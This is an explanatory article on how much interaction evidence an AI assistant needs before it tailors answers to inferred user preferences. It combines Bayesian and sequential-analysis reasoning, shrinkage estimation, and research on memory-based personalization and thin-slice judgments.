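# How much interaction evidence an assistant needs before personalizing to inferred user preferences

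## What an assistant decides when it personalizes

An AI assistant personalizes when it changes a response because of something it believes about the user. Sometimes the user has told it directly, for instance by typing "keep it brief" into a settings page. Other times the assistant infers it from how the user writes or what they chose before, and the inference may be wrong. Rich (1983) pointed out in *Users are individuals* that a system that builds its own picture of its users will fill it mostly with guesses, and so needs to represent how sure it is of each one.

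Suppose a new user sends three messages in one afternoon, none longer than ten words, and the assistant guesses that the user wants short answers. If the next question could be answered in two lines or two pages, the assistant has to decide whether to act on that guess.

### Three options and two errors

The assistant can keep its default response, the one it would give a user it knows nothing about. It can ask the user how much detail they want, or it can act on the guess and answer briefly. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes the same choice for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability and the expected benefits and drawbacks, LookOut waited, opened a dialog about the user's intentions, or tried to fill in an appointment.

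Whether acting is right depends on something the assistant cannot see, namely what the user wants. Horvitz crossed the user's goal with the system's choice and got four outcomes, two of which are errors. For the example they look like this:

| | The user wants short answers | The user does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant answers briefly** | Good fit | Personalizing wrongly |
| **Assistant keeps the default** | Failing to personalize | Good fit |

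Personalizing wrongly can deprive users of critical information. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) asked five language models 100 everyday questions on subjects such as health, money and safety, varying only what each model's memory held about the user. Adding the line "Prefers short, simple answers" made all five models leave out a critical fact more often. The share of answers with such an omission rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and from 4% to 12% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Between 78% and 96% of the deficient answers gave no sign that anything was missing. The user in this experiment had asked for brevity, but the models applied the request to questions it was never about. If an assistant guessed this preference wrongly, someone who never wanted brevity would be exposed to the same omissions. Cahyono did not demonstrate harm to real people. When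 a language model played the user and made plans from the answers, it made harmful or uninformed plans about equally often with and without the brevity line.

An assistant that fails to personalize gives the user a worse answer than it could have. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated people's tastes from about 115,000 votes on Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers to their own prompt. They then simulated a system that chooses among the answers of ten models. Using only the prompt, the system beat the best single model 54% of the time. When it also used the user's tastes, it won 65% of the time. These figures are predictions from the estimated tastes, not results from new human votes, and they assume the system already has perfect knowledge of each user. Still, they give a rough estimate of how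 much users could gain from personalization over a default.

Users also notice an overly long answer more easily than an overly short one. They can see that they got two pages instead of two lines and complain, but when a two-line answer leaves out a warning, they can't tell that it is missing. Complaints will therefore correct an overly long default sooner than an overly short guess, and a lack of complaints about brevity is weaker evidence than it might seem that the short answers serve the user well.

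An assistant can ask users what they prefer instead of inferring it, but earlier work cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), a study of indirect feedback, suggests that frequent requests for feedback can lower satisfaction. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that asks only when the expected improvement from the answer outweighs the burden of the question. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied more preferences than a model trained to clarify requests and asked about a fifth as many questions. When the simulated users could easily correct the assistant afterwards, it often calculated that asking would be no better than acting and waiting for the correction.

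Developers give similar guidance. In the Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to identify which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask where appropriate. Under a more detailed OpenAI rule, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, the assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. It should normally attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear.

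An assistant can also act on a guess in milder ways. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week. Horvitz recommended this kind of "doing less" under uncertainty. In the example, the equivalent is a moderately short answer that keeps every warning and offers more detail. Cahyono tried something similar by having each model list the must-know points before it saw the user's profile and then write the simple version. In a condition that combined stored traits with a direct request for simplicity, this cut the share of Gemini's answers with a missing fact from 68% to 44%. No model fully returned to its level without the profile.

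### What kind of belief the assistant holds

"This user wants short answers" can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

A stated preference comes from the user's own words, while an inferred one is the assistant's conclusion from behaviour or other indirect signs. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes explicit signals as highly informative but sparse. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) attributes this sparseness to users being reluctant to state their preferences, unable to articulate them or unaware of them. Rich made a similar case for inference in 1983, adding that people do not want to answer a long list of questions before starting work.

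Even a stated preference is good evidence only about the thing it names. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed a dataset in which 1,396 people rated how much seven qualities, such as factuality and helpfulness, mattered to them, then scored answers from 21 language models. People's written requests for shorter or longer answers predicted how strongly they rewarded long answers, but the relative importance they gave to the seven qualities did not.

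A lasting preference also differs from a momentary need. In Rich's example, a customer asks a ticket clerk about the next plane to New York, and the clerk correctly infers that the customer wants one with a free seat. The same customer may come back tomorrow to meet somebody arriving from New York, and that inference will no longer apply. Fradkin and colleagues describe a user who usually likes detailed explanations but wants a short one today. *CUPID* (2025), a test of personalized assistants, starts from the premise that one person holds distinct preferences in different contexts. Chen and colleagues' data support this premise. For most of the features they measured, people's weights varied from one conversation to the next at least as much as they varied stably between people. The three brief messages in the example could come from someone who always wants brevity, or from someone typing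 on a phone at a bus stop. Some users may have no settled preference for further observation to uncover.

Finally, inferring a preference from a trait or demographic attribute takes a further guess. An assistant might go from "this user is anxious about numbers" to "this user wants less detail", but an anxious person may well want more explanation. Cahyono tested a memory entry that described the user as anxious and bad with numbers but contained no request. Compared with irrelevant entries of similar length, it made three of the five models omit critical facts more often, by 7 to 12 percentage points. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) proposed using stereotypes to build a user model quickly from little information. In the data of Chen and colleagues, however, adding demographics and experience with AI to a model that predicted which answers people would prefer lowered its accuracy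 by about half a percentage point.

### Base rates, cues and confidence

The base rate of a preference is how common it is among users, before anything is known about a particular user. The base rate for preferring short answers seems to be low. Fradkin and colleagues estimated that 9% of Arena users prefer the shorter of two otherwise matching answers. Chen and colleagues used software rules to search written feedback and found that 7% of participants asked for shorter answers and 24% asked for longer ones. The rules missed most such requests, so the true shares are probably higher, and a request is not the same as a preference. Still, people who want less text are a minority in both sets of figures. Fradkin and colleagues also estimated that 46% of users dislike emoji, so a guess that a user dislikes emoji starts near even odds, much higher than a guess that the user prefers brevity. Arena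 voters may differ from a particular assistant's users, so a developer would want the base rate for its own users.

A cue is any observation that bears on the preference, such as a short message. Its strength is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the cue comes from users who have the preference than from users who lack it. If people who love long answers sent short messages as often as everyone else, the ratio would be one, and the cue would be useless however often it appeared. The real ratio for message length is unknown, but Chen and colleagues give some reason to think it is modest. People in their data rewarded longer answers somewhat less when their own prompt was short. This difference was small compared with the overall reward for length, so people who wrote fairly short prompts still tended to favour the longer answer.

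The assistant combines the base rate with the cues to get the posterior, the probability that this user has the preference given everything observed so far. A weak cue for a rare preference leaves the posterior low. After three brief messages, the assistant should think it more likely than before that the user wants short answers, but probably still less likely than not.

An assistant is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its results, so that about 70% of the guesses it makes with 70% confidence turn out right. A poorly calibrated assistant cannot use its confidence to choose among the three options, because that confidence does not reliably indicate how often it is wrong.

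An assistant can also reach the same posterior probability from different kinds of evidence. In *Vision*, a position paper on home assistants, An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that might adjust the lights by itself when it has repeatedly seen what this person likes in the same situation, but should only suggest the change when the situation is new. If a probability rests mainly on other people's habits, a single question to this user could change it a lot.

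Cold start is the extreme case, in which the system has little or no data on a new user, so the assistant has almost nothing but the base rate to go on. Rich advised starting with the known characteristics of the whole user community and gradually adjusting the model to the individual as evidence came in.

### How an assistant carries evidence forward

What an assistant can infer about a user depends on what information it keeps. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a brief from the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes the main methods of keeping it. Within a conversation, software attaches the earlier messages, or a summary of them, to each new prompt. Full messages give the model the user's original wording and its context, but with either method the evidence is usually lost when the user starts a new session.

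Long-term memory gets around this by summarizing a conversation or extracting facts from it, storing the result and supplying it to the model in later sessions, as several commercial assistants now do. But a tentative guess can be stored as a flat statement. In one of Cahyono's tests, a user remarked during a chat about something like organizing a garage that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. GPT-6 Luna's saved note read, "The user gets anxious easily and finds numbers and forms difficult". The note doesn't record that the evidence was a single remark. In the running example, a note reading "prefers short answers" would likewise omit the three messages behind it, and would not show in a later session whether the preference was guessed or requested. Such notes don't meet Rich's requirement that the system keep track of how sure it is.

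One partial remedy is to make the model decide for each request which inferred preferences to use. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) includes a prompt that requires the model to mark each past conversation "Apply" or "Suppress" before answering, based on whether the preferences it implies suit the current request.

A system can also learn from choices, using a statistical model that updates its estimate of a user's tastes each time the user picks one of two answers. Fradkin and colleagues simulated such a learner, whose first estimate for every user was the distribution of tastes in the population. A statistical estimate keeps the uncertainty that a written note omits, though users may find a string of numbers harder to inspect than a sentence. Retraining the language model is another option, but Sampson and Bogen noted in 2025 that developers mostly did this for groups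 of users or subject areas and seldom for one person.

### Why a count of messages is a poor measure

A fixed number of messages, such as ten, is a poor threshold for personalizing because messages differ greatly in how much they reveal about the user, and ten of them may reveal nothing. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated daily dialogue, includes conversations that disclose nothing about the user. When its simulated users do convey a preference, they do so in ways that range from a direct statement in a single turn to hints that make sense only when the assistant combines several sessions.

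The evidence from separate messages also overlaps. If the user in the example was on a phone all afternoon, the three short messages share one cause and amount to little more than one piece of evidence. Counting them as three would make the assistant overconfident.

A user's reaction to an answer tends to be better evidence of the length they want than the wording of their request, but it also needs interpreting. Rich observed that a user who rephrases a request probably didn't get what they wanted, but the rephrasing doesn't show whether the first answer was too long, too short or simply wrong. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tried to improve models with such indirect feedback from real chat logs. This helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

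A complaint such as "that was far too long" has a high likelihood ratio because few people who like long answers would write it. One such message can outweigh an afternoon of terse ones. The results of Chen and colleagues fit this. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight when they scored later answers. By contrast, more earlier conversations did not clearly improve predictions of which answers a person would prefer. Written feedback improved accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points, partly because most participants never made an explicit request that the rules could detect.

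A complaint that answers are too long is evidence only of a preference about length. In one of Cahyono's conditions, the user had twice made this complaint. GPT-6 Luna then omitted a critical fact from 33% of its answers, compared with 4% when there was no such history. This effect was larger than that of a saved preference for brevity. The complaints justified a shorter answer about where to put a generator, but not one that omitted the carbon monoxide warning.

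## How belief about a user should grow with evidence

Bayes' rule determines how far each cue should shift the assistant's belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, and 90% to odds of 9.

### Multiplying the odds

Each cue multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

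posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate. Suppose that 20% of users want short answers, and that 60% of their messages are brief, compared with 40% of other users' messages. These figures are invented to illustrate a minority preference and a weak cue. A brief message has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, so it multiplies the odds that the user wants short answers by 1.5, while a long message divides them by 1.5.

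| Brief messages in a row | Odds | Probability that the user wants short answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.84 | 46% |
| 6 | 2.85 | 74% |
| 8 | 6.41 | 87% |
| 9 | 9.61 | 91% |

For the user who sent three brief messages in one afternoon, confidence reaches 46%. Reaching 90% takes nine brief messages in a row. Whether 90% is the right threshold depends on how harmful each of the two errors is.

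These numbers depend heavily on the base rate. If only 9% of users had the preference, as Fradkin and colleagues estimate for the shorter of two matching answers, the assistant would need twelve brief messages in a row. If 46% had it, as they estimate for disliking emoji, it would need six cues of the same strength. An assistant that ignored the base rate, as people often do, would start from even odds and report 92% after six brief messages, when the correct figure in the example is 74%.

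An assistant needs fewer cues when each one is stronger. Two cues with a likelihood ratio of 6 can replace the nine brief messages, since 0.25 × 6 × 6 = 9, and odds of 9 to 1 are a probability of 90%. A user asking the assistant to summarize its last answer might be a cue of this strength. A developer may gain more from finding one such cue than from logging many more messages.

### Why mixed cues take longer

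In this example, a user who wants short answers still writes a long message 40% of the time, so there is only a 1% chance that their first nine messages are all brief. Each long message cancels a brief one, so the assistant has to wait until brief messages outnumber long ones by nine. Ten messages from this user contain six brief and four long ones on average, a lead of two, so a lead of nine takes an average of 45 messages. The number varies widely from user to user, with a standard deviation of about 33.

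This reasoning comes from sequential analysis, the branch of statistics in which the number of observations depends on their results. Wald (1945) developed its central method, the sequential probability ratio test, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The observer multiplies the likelihood ratios together as they come in, accepts the hypothesis if the product passes an upper limit, rejects it if the product falls below a lower limit, and otherwise keeps collecting observations. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, so an assistant with only weak cues will need many of them, however it combines them.

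A lower limit saves time but means the assistant can drop a correct guess. Suppose it drops the guess that a user wants short answers once the probability falls below 5%, which happens when long messages lead by four. It then decides after about 32 messages on average for users who want short answers, and after about 19 for everyone else. It wrongly drops the guess for 19% of the users who want short answers and wrongly accepts it for 2% of the others. Because the others are four times as numerous, they make up 9% of the users for whom it accepts the guess, which is the error rate expected from a well-calibrated confidence of 91%.

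### Preferences that come in degrees

Wanting short answers is often a matter of degree. One user's ideal answer may run to 100 words and another's to 400. To estimate such a quantity from a few observations, the assistant can use shrinkage, which pulls the estimate for one user towards the population average:

estimate = w × user's average + (1 − w) × population average, where w = n/(n + k)

Here n is the number of observations of this user. The constant k is the within-user variance (how much one user's observations scatter around that user's own average) divided by the between-user variance (how much users' averages differ). If users resemble each other and each fluctuates a lot, k is large and the assistant should stay close to the population average. When n equals k, the user's own average and the population average count equally.

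The table below uses k = 4. It assumes a population average of 300 words and a user whose observations so far average 100.

| Observations of the user (n) | Weight on the user's own data | Estimated ideal length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 260 words |
| 4 | 0.5 | 200 words |
| 16 | 0.8 | 140 words |

*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) gives the rule in an equivalent form. The weight on the population average is D/(A + D), where A is the between-person variance and D is the sampling variance of one person's average. With n observations, D is the within-person variance divided by n, so the weight on the person's own data can be rearranged to n/(n + k).

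They tried the method on 18 baseball players, using each player's first 45 turns at bat to predict his batting average for the rest of the season. Using the early averages themselves as predictions gave a total squared error of 17.56, on a scale that makes the players' errors comparable. Shrinkage cut this to 5.01 and brought the prediction closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players. It gave each player's own average a weight of only 0.209, which implies a k of about 170. Luck affects each turn at bat so much that even 45 turns are weak evidence of how one professional differs from another.

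Shrinkage reduces the total error, but it can be inaccurate for unusual individuals. Clemente, whom the researchers included because he was an exceptional hitter, started the season at .400. Shrinkage lowered his estimate to .290, and he hit .346 afterwards. Efron and Morris therefore also tested a version that limits how far the method may move anyone's estimate, which put Clemente at .334. The limit made the estimate worse for Munson, who started at .178 and then hit .316, by lowering it from .244 to .233. An extreme start can come from an unusual person or from chance, and we can't tell which from the early record alone. The same is true of a user whose first few requests all favour brevity.

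The right k for an assistant depends on the preference. Chen and colleagues found that most of the tastes they measured varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people, which implies a k of one or more for those tastes. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) give a more exact figure for psychological traits in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*. For each of 1,667 Reddit users, they took three posts from different forums and had a language model fill in questionnaires on personality, values, motivation and risk as if it had written each post. About 73% of the variance was within persons and 27% between them, so k is about 2.7. One post would then get a weight of 27%, and reaching 80% would take eleven posts.

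*Personas Are Not People* (2026) notes that the within-person share includes measurement noise. This doesn't change the weight, because noise makes a single observation less informative just as a passing mood does, but better measurement could lower k. The noise may be considerable, since the two scoring methods that Harry and colleagues compared had an average correlation of only 0.06 on individual traits. They attribute this low agreement to differences in calibration and note that both methods gave similar variance shares.

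### Messages that share a cause

Both calculations so far treat observations as independent, which messages from one conversation often aren't. Statisticians face the same difficulty when they survey students from one class or patients from one clinic. They correct for it with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information:

effective sample size = m/(1 + (m − 1)r)

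Here m is the number of observations from one group and r is the correlation between them. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* describes the divisor, called the design effect, as the factor by which researchers must enlarge a study to make up for grouping. Ten messages from one conversation with r = 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent messages, while ten messages from ten unrelated conversations would count as ten. A hundred messages from the one conversation would still count as just under two, because the result can never exceed 1/r.

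Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found such ceilings in a more general model and called them "remarkably low". Even a slight correlation matters when the group is large. In an example from *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a correlation of 0.01 among 1,000 subjects produces a design effect of about 11, so the 1,000 subjects provide about as much information as 91 independent ones.

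In the running example, ten brief messages in a row would raise the probability that the user wants short answers to 94% if treated as independent. With the correction, they count as 1.8 messages and raise it to only 34%. This figure is approximate, because the formula strictly applies to averages and the true correlation between messages in a chat is unknown. In educational research most correlations lie between 0 and 0.2, and at 0.2 the ten messages would count as 3.6. Whatever the exact value, a brief message in a new conversation next week is stronger evidence than another one this afternoon.

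### Evidence that goes out of date

Waiting for next week has a cost of its own, since the user may change in the meantime. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, worked out the best way to update when the truth can switch between two options, with a fixed probability H at every step. Before using each new cue, the observer allows for the chance that a switch has just happened:

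probability before the new cue = (1 − H) × old probability + H × (1 − old probability)

This makes old evidence count for less over time and limits confidence. With H at 5%, the assistant should never be more than 95% sure before the next cue arrives, however long the history. When H is zero, the rule reduces to the plain multiplication above, and when H is 50%, past evidence has no effect.

In this model a belief drifts towards even odds, but a belief about a minority preference should drift back to the base rate. Suppose that 20% of users hold a preference, and that each month a user has a 5% chance of taking on the preference of a randomly chosen user. A 90% belief that this user holds the preference would then fall to 58% after a year without new evidence, and would keep falling towards 20%.

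*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how often preferences change. It followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named an experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may be inconsistent rating. Still, the figures suggest that an assistant should consider events in a user's life as well as the time that has passed, because a new job, for example, may quickly make a preference outdated.

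Language models have difficulty updating inferred preferences. Li and colleagues gave 25 models six months of simulated conversation in which a life event changed one of the user's preferences. When the event happened, the user mentioned it but not the changed preference. When the models answered wrongly, they picked the outdated preference 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers. The excess is small, but all 25 models showed it. Their choices depended little on how often the history expressed the old and new preferences, whereas Bayes' rule would give recent repetition considerable weight. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, given only the relevant conversations, gained 22 percentage points in accuracy when the researchers added one sentence stating the change.

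Some memory systems lower their confidence in a belief as it ages. *CAPTURE* (2026) describes one that sorts beliefs into three layers, with base decay rates of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5 per day (half-lives of about 69 days, 7 days and 33 hours), adjusted by a learned component. The developers chose these rates by testing several values on validation data, so another group of users might need different ones. The system also treats a request for brevity in a standup, a short daily team meeting, as applying only to standups. Limiting where such a request applies matters more than making it expire sooner.

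Lowering confidence in an old belief over time is of little use if the statement behind it stays in memory without being marked as outdated. In a small test of two open-weight models, *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) found that an obsolete statement could override a correction even when the model had retrieved both.

### Users without a fixed preference

Suppose one user picked the shorter answer in 5 of 10 comparisons, and another did so in 500 of 1,000. The assistant knows the second user's habits far more precisely, but its best estimate of the chance that either user picks the shorter answer next is 50%. An and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge about the user, which more data reduce, from uncertainty that comes from variability in what the user wants, which remains however much data the assistant has.

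In the shrinkage model with k = 4, stable differences between users account for 20% of the variance in what people want on a given occasion. Knowing a user's average perfectly would therefore remove only 20% of the variance in the assistant's prediction for the next request, and sixteen observations already remove 16%. The other 80% depends on the occasion, such as whether the user is in a hurry.

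Once an assistant knows what a user usually prefers, a question about the present situation can be more useful than a longer history. An and colleagues give the example of an assistant that controls window blinds. If it knows only other people's habits, it might ask whether this user usually wants the blinds closed when the sun reaches the desk. If it already knows that, it might ask whether the user is working at the screen right now. When neither questions nor observation reveal what the user prefers, they suggest that the assistant stop looking for a single preferred action and either rotate among acceptable ones or choose the one that is easiest to reverse.

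This case is hard to recognize. A user who chooses five short answers and five long ones may not care about length, or may want short answers about facts and long ones about code, a distinction the assistant has not yet made. If the assistant's predictions have stopped improving even after it takes the topic and situation into account, more observations of the same kind probably won't help.

### Unknown ratios and missing explanations

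The inputs to this calculation are usually inexact. Suppose the true shares of brief messages are 55% and 45% instead of 60% and 40%. The likelihood ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.22, and the average wait for 90% confidence rises from 45 messages to 180. An assistant that kept using the old ratio would report 91% when brief messages outnumbered the rest by nine, while the true probability was 60%. To measure the ratio, a developer needs a group of users whose preferences are already known, perhaps because they chose a setting. But people who change settings may write differently from everyone else.

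Without these ratios, developers may set evidence requirements by trial. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark built from real social-media histories, notes that a user who scrolls past a post may dislike it or may just be busy or distracted. A model proposes up to three preferences that might explain each clearer action, and the benchmark keeps only those that other actions support. An explicit action, such as a like, earns one point, and an implicit action earns half a point. A lasting preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit or 50 points (100 actions) if it is implicit. A short-term intent needs only three points.

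Adding points resembles updating by Bayes' rule, which can be done by adding the logarithms of likelihood ratios. But the builders chose these point values because they worked on their dataset, and the score itself doesn't give a probability. The high totals do show that the builders put little trust in any single action.

A harder problem is that Bayes' rule compares only the explanations it is given. In the running example, users who don't want short answers send brief messages 40% of the time on average. Suppose a quarter of these users are habitually terse and send brief messages 90% of the time, while the rest do so about 23% of the time. The average is still 40%, and one brief message still raises the probability that a user wants short answers to 27%. But after nine brief messages in a row, that probability is 2.5%, compared with 91% in the simpler model, because habitual terseness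 explains an unbroken run far better than a wish for short answers does.

A user with no fixed preference causes a similar failure. If this user sends brief and long messages equally often, neither original hypothesis fits. A test that stops when belief reaches 90% or falls below 5% will still accept "wants short answers" 31% of the time and reject it the rest. Observing for longer doesn't help, because the test can only choose between those two hypotheses.

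No developer can list every preference a user might have. A partial safeguard is to reserve some probability for "something else" and to check whether the leading explanation predicts the user's behaviour well, not just better than the alternatives. In the terse-user example, a run of nine brief messages has a 1% chance if the user wants short answers. That should prompt a search for another explanation, even though the simple calculation gives 91% confidence.

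### Keeping the evidence with the belief

When the numbers are this uncertain, an assistant can at least record why it believes something. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian updating for a changing user as the rationale for a memory system, but calculates no probabilities because exact inference over ordinary conversation is intractable. Instead, a language model writes each belief as a line of text with four parts: the claim, the evidence for it, the situations it covers, and whether it is active, superseded or retracted. For example, a record of "prefers short answers" could state that the evidence is three messages from one afternoon and that the scope is unclear, so a later session could treat the preference as a tentative guess.

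The extra fields raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test of personalized answers by 1.3 percentage points for one answering model and 1.9 for another, compared with plain notes from a writer trained on the same examples. Targeted tests showed why the gain wasn't larger. Lu and colleagues wrote ten histories in which a user withdrew a preference. The memory recorded the withdrawal all ten times, but one answering model answered accordingly only once and the other only twice. In a test of scope, where a preference applied only in a partner's company and the user was alone, one model answered correctly in all ten cases, up from seven with plain notes, while the other did so in two. A developer who stores evidence beside each belief therefore still has to test whether the answering model uses it.

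## Experiments on first impressions: accuracy by length of exposure

Psychologists have measured how much people can tell about a stranger from a brief look. They compare people's judgments with an independent measure of what the stranger is like or how the stranger performs, to see how accurate quick judgments are and whether watching for longer improves them. The judges are human and usually watch video, so the results apply to an assistant only with some adjustment.

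### What judges can tell in under five minutes

Ambady and Rosenthal (1992), in *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences*, named short samples of behaviour "thin slices". They gathered 44 studies in which untrained judges saw, heard or read no more than five minutes of someone's behaviour. Each study compared the judgments with an outcome, such as whether the person was lying, how students rated a teacher or whether a patient was depressed. After combining studies that used the same people, Ambady and Rosenthal had 38 independent results. All 38 correlations between judgment and outcome were positive, and they averaged .39.

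They translate .39 into correct classifications nearly 70% of the time. This figure applies to outcomes with two equally common values, where guessing would be right half the time. If judgments and outcomes both follow bell curves and we split each into a high half and a low half, about 63% of classifications are correct. The judges clearly beat chance but still made many mistakes.

Longer observation made no visible difference:

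| Total time observed | Number of results | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 7 | .33 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 7 | .44 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 16 | .39 |
| 2 to 3 minutes | 1 | .24 |
| 3 to 4 minutes | 3 | .39 |
| 4 to 5 minutes | 4 | .45 |

In *Half a Minute*, Ambady and Rosenthal (1993) showed nine undergraduates silent video of 13 graduate students teaching at a private university, with three ten-second clips of each teacher. The undergraduates rated every clip on 15 qualities, such as warmth, confidence and competence. Each teacher's combined score correlated .76 with the end-of-semester evaluations from that teacher's own students. Adjusting for the teachers' attractiveness lowered the correlation only to .74. When the researchers repeated the study with 13 high school teachers, using the principal's ratings instead of student evaluations, the correlation was .68.

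These correlations are high, but they are imprecise because each group had only 13 teachers. A standard calculation gives the first one a 95% confidence interval of .36 to .92.

Ambady and Rosenthal then shortened the clips. Across both groups of teachers, the correlation was .72 with ten-second clips, .46 with five-second clips and .54 with two-second clips. The differences were not statistically significant, so they concluded that a total of thirty seconds of video gave no significant advantage over six.

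### Showing the same people for longer

A fairer test of exposure uses clips of the same people at different lengths. Carney, Colvin and Hall (2007), in *A Thin Slice Perspective on the Accuracy of First Impressions*, filmed pairs of college students getting acquainted for five minutes and chose 30 of the students as targets. They randomly assigned 334 judges to clips of 5, 20, 45, 60 or 300 seconds, with sound. The shorter clips came from the first, third or fifth minute.

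Each judge rated ten targets on positive and negative emotion, intelligence and the Big Five, the five broad traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality. For the Big Five, the researchers compared the judges' ratings with the average of reports by the targets, their friends and their parents. They measured intelligence with a written test, and trained coders rated the emotions from the video. The accuracy score for each judge and quality was the correlation between the judge's ratings and these measures across the ten targets.

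| Quality judged | 5 seconds | 20 seconds | 60 seconds | 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .22 | .41 | .52 | .55 |
| Conscientiousness | .21 | .26 | .34 | .39 |
| Neuroticism (proneness to worry) | .14 | .19 | .22 | .29 |
| Openness to experience | .10 | .22 | .16 | .21 |
| Agreeableness | .04 | .09 | .17 | .21 |
| Negative emotion | .31 | .35 | .33 | .28 |
| Positive emotion | .06 | .28 | .20 | .26 |
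| Intelligence | .24 | .20 | .24 | .21 |
| Average of all eight | .17 | .25 | .28 | .31 |

Average accuracy rose with exposure, and more than half of the gain came between 5 and 20 seconds. Most of the improvement was in extraversion, conscientiousness, agreeableness and positive emotion. Judges rated negative emotion and intelligence about as accurately after 5 seconds as after 5 minutes.

Carney and colleagues recommend 60-second clips to researchers who want the most accuracy for the time spent. Judges were generally significantly more accurate after one-minute clips than after shorter ones, and five minutes gave no significant further gain. However, only 24 judges watched the full five minutes, compared with more than 70 at each other length, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

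When a clip was taken could matter more than how long it was. Judges' accuracy on extraversion was near zero (.02) with five-second clips from the first minute, but .42 with clips of the same length from the third minute. Carney and colleagues suggest that strangers are nervous at first and behave more typically once they relax.

*Capturing Behavior in Small Doses* (Murphy and Hall, 2021) reviews a later online experiment that found less benefit from longer exposure. In the experiment, 431 people were randomly assigned to watch clips of the same eight strangers lasting 30 seconds, one minute, three minutes or five minutes. All the clips of a given stranger started at the same moment. For all traits combined, accuracy was above chance at every length but did not reliably increase with longer clips. Judgments of extraversion did become more accurate, while judgments of openness became slightly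 less accurate. A simpler analysis of the same data found a small overall increase in accuracy with clip length.

Two features of this experiment make it hard to rule out a benefit. Accuracy appeared to drop between three and five minutes, possibly because people watching at home lost interest. With only eight strangers, the results may also depend on which eight were chosen.

### Why the results seem to conflict

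The 1992 meta-analysis compared different studies, and as Murphy and Hall point out, studies that used longer clips also differed in other ways. One difference was what people had to judge. Judges were less accurate at detecting lies than at predicting other outcomes. The average correlation was .31 for lies and .47 for social outcomes such as teaching quality. Four of the seven results from clips under 30 seconds concerned social outcomes, while all four from clips of two to four minutes concerned lies, so the harder task could have cancelled out a benefit of longer exposure. Ambady and Rosenthal also looked for a benefit within each type of outcome and found none, but that left one to seven results for each length.

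The 1993 experiments avoided this problem by using the same teachers throughout, but 26 teachers are too few to show whether a fall from .72 to .54 was due to chance. A fall of that size would matter in practice, so the results are compatible with either no effect of length or a substantial one.

Researchers also calculate accuracy in different ways. Ambady and Rosenthal averaged the ratings of several judges before comparing them with the outcome, which cancels out many individual errors. Carney and colleagues scored each judge separately. In the first teacher experiment, the average of nine judges had a reliability of .85, so it would agree closely with the average of another nine, while a single judge had a reliability of .36. The nine-judge average correlated at .76 with the student evaluations. The standard correction for unreliable ratings implies that a single judge's ratings would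 have correlated at about .49.

This helps explain why the teacher experiments found much higher accuracy than Carney and colleagues did. It can also distort estimates of how much extra observation improves accuracy. *The more the better but more of which* (2020) found that accuracy rose as researchers added situations rated by different observers, but much of the gain came from having more observers.

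An assistant that makes one guess about a user is closer to a single judge than to a panel. Running the same model nine times would probably help less than asking nine people, because the runs share training and tend to make the same mistakes. The formula for messages that share a cause also applies here.

Some traits are easier to see than others. People show extraversion by talking a lot and being energetic, while much of neuroticism consists of worries that they may keep to themselves. In both experiments that varied exposure, accuracy improved most clearly for extraversion, the most visible trait, even though one might expect extra time to help more with hidden traits. Longer observation helps when people keep showing relevant behaviour, but a trait they rarely show in a given setting can stay hidden however long the judge watches.

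### Longer acquaintance and better information

Accuracy continues to improve beyond five minutes, but slowly. *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a textbook chapter by the psychologist Funder, describes an experiment he and Blackman published in 1998. Judges watched one to six five-minute recordings of a person in conversation and then described that person's personality. Agreement between the judges' descriptions and the person's own rose from .21 after five minutes to .27 after thirty.

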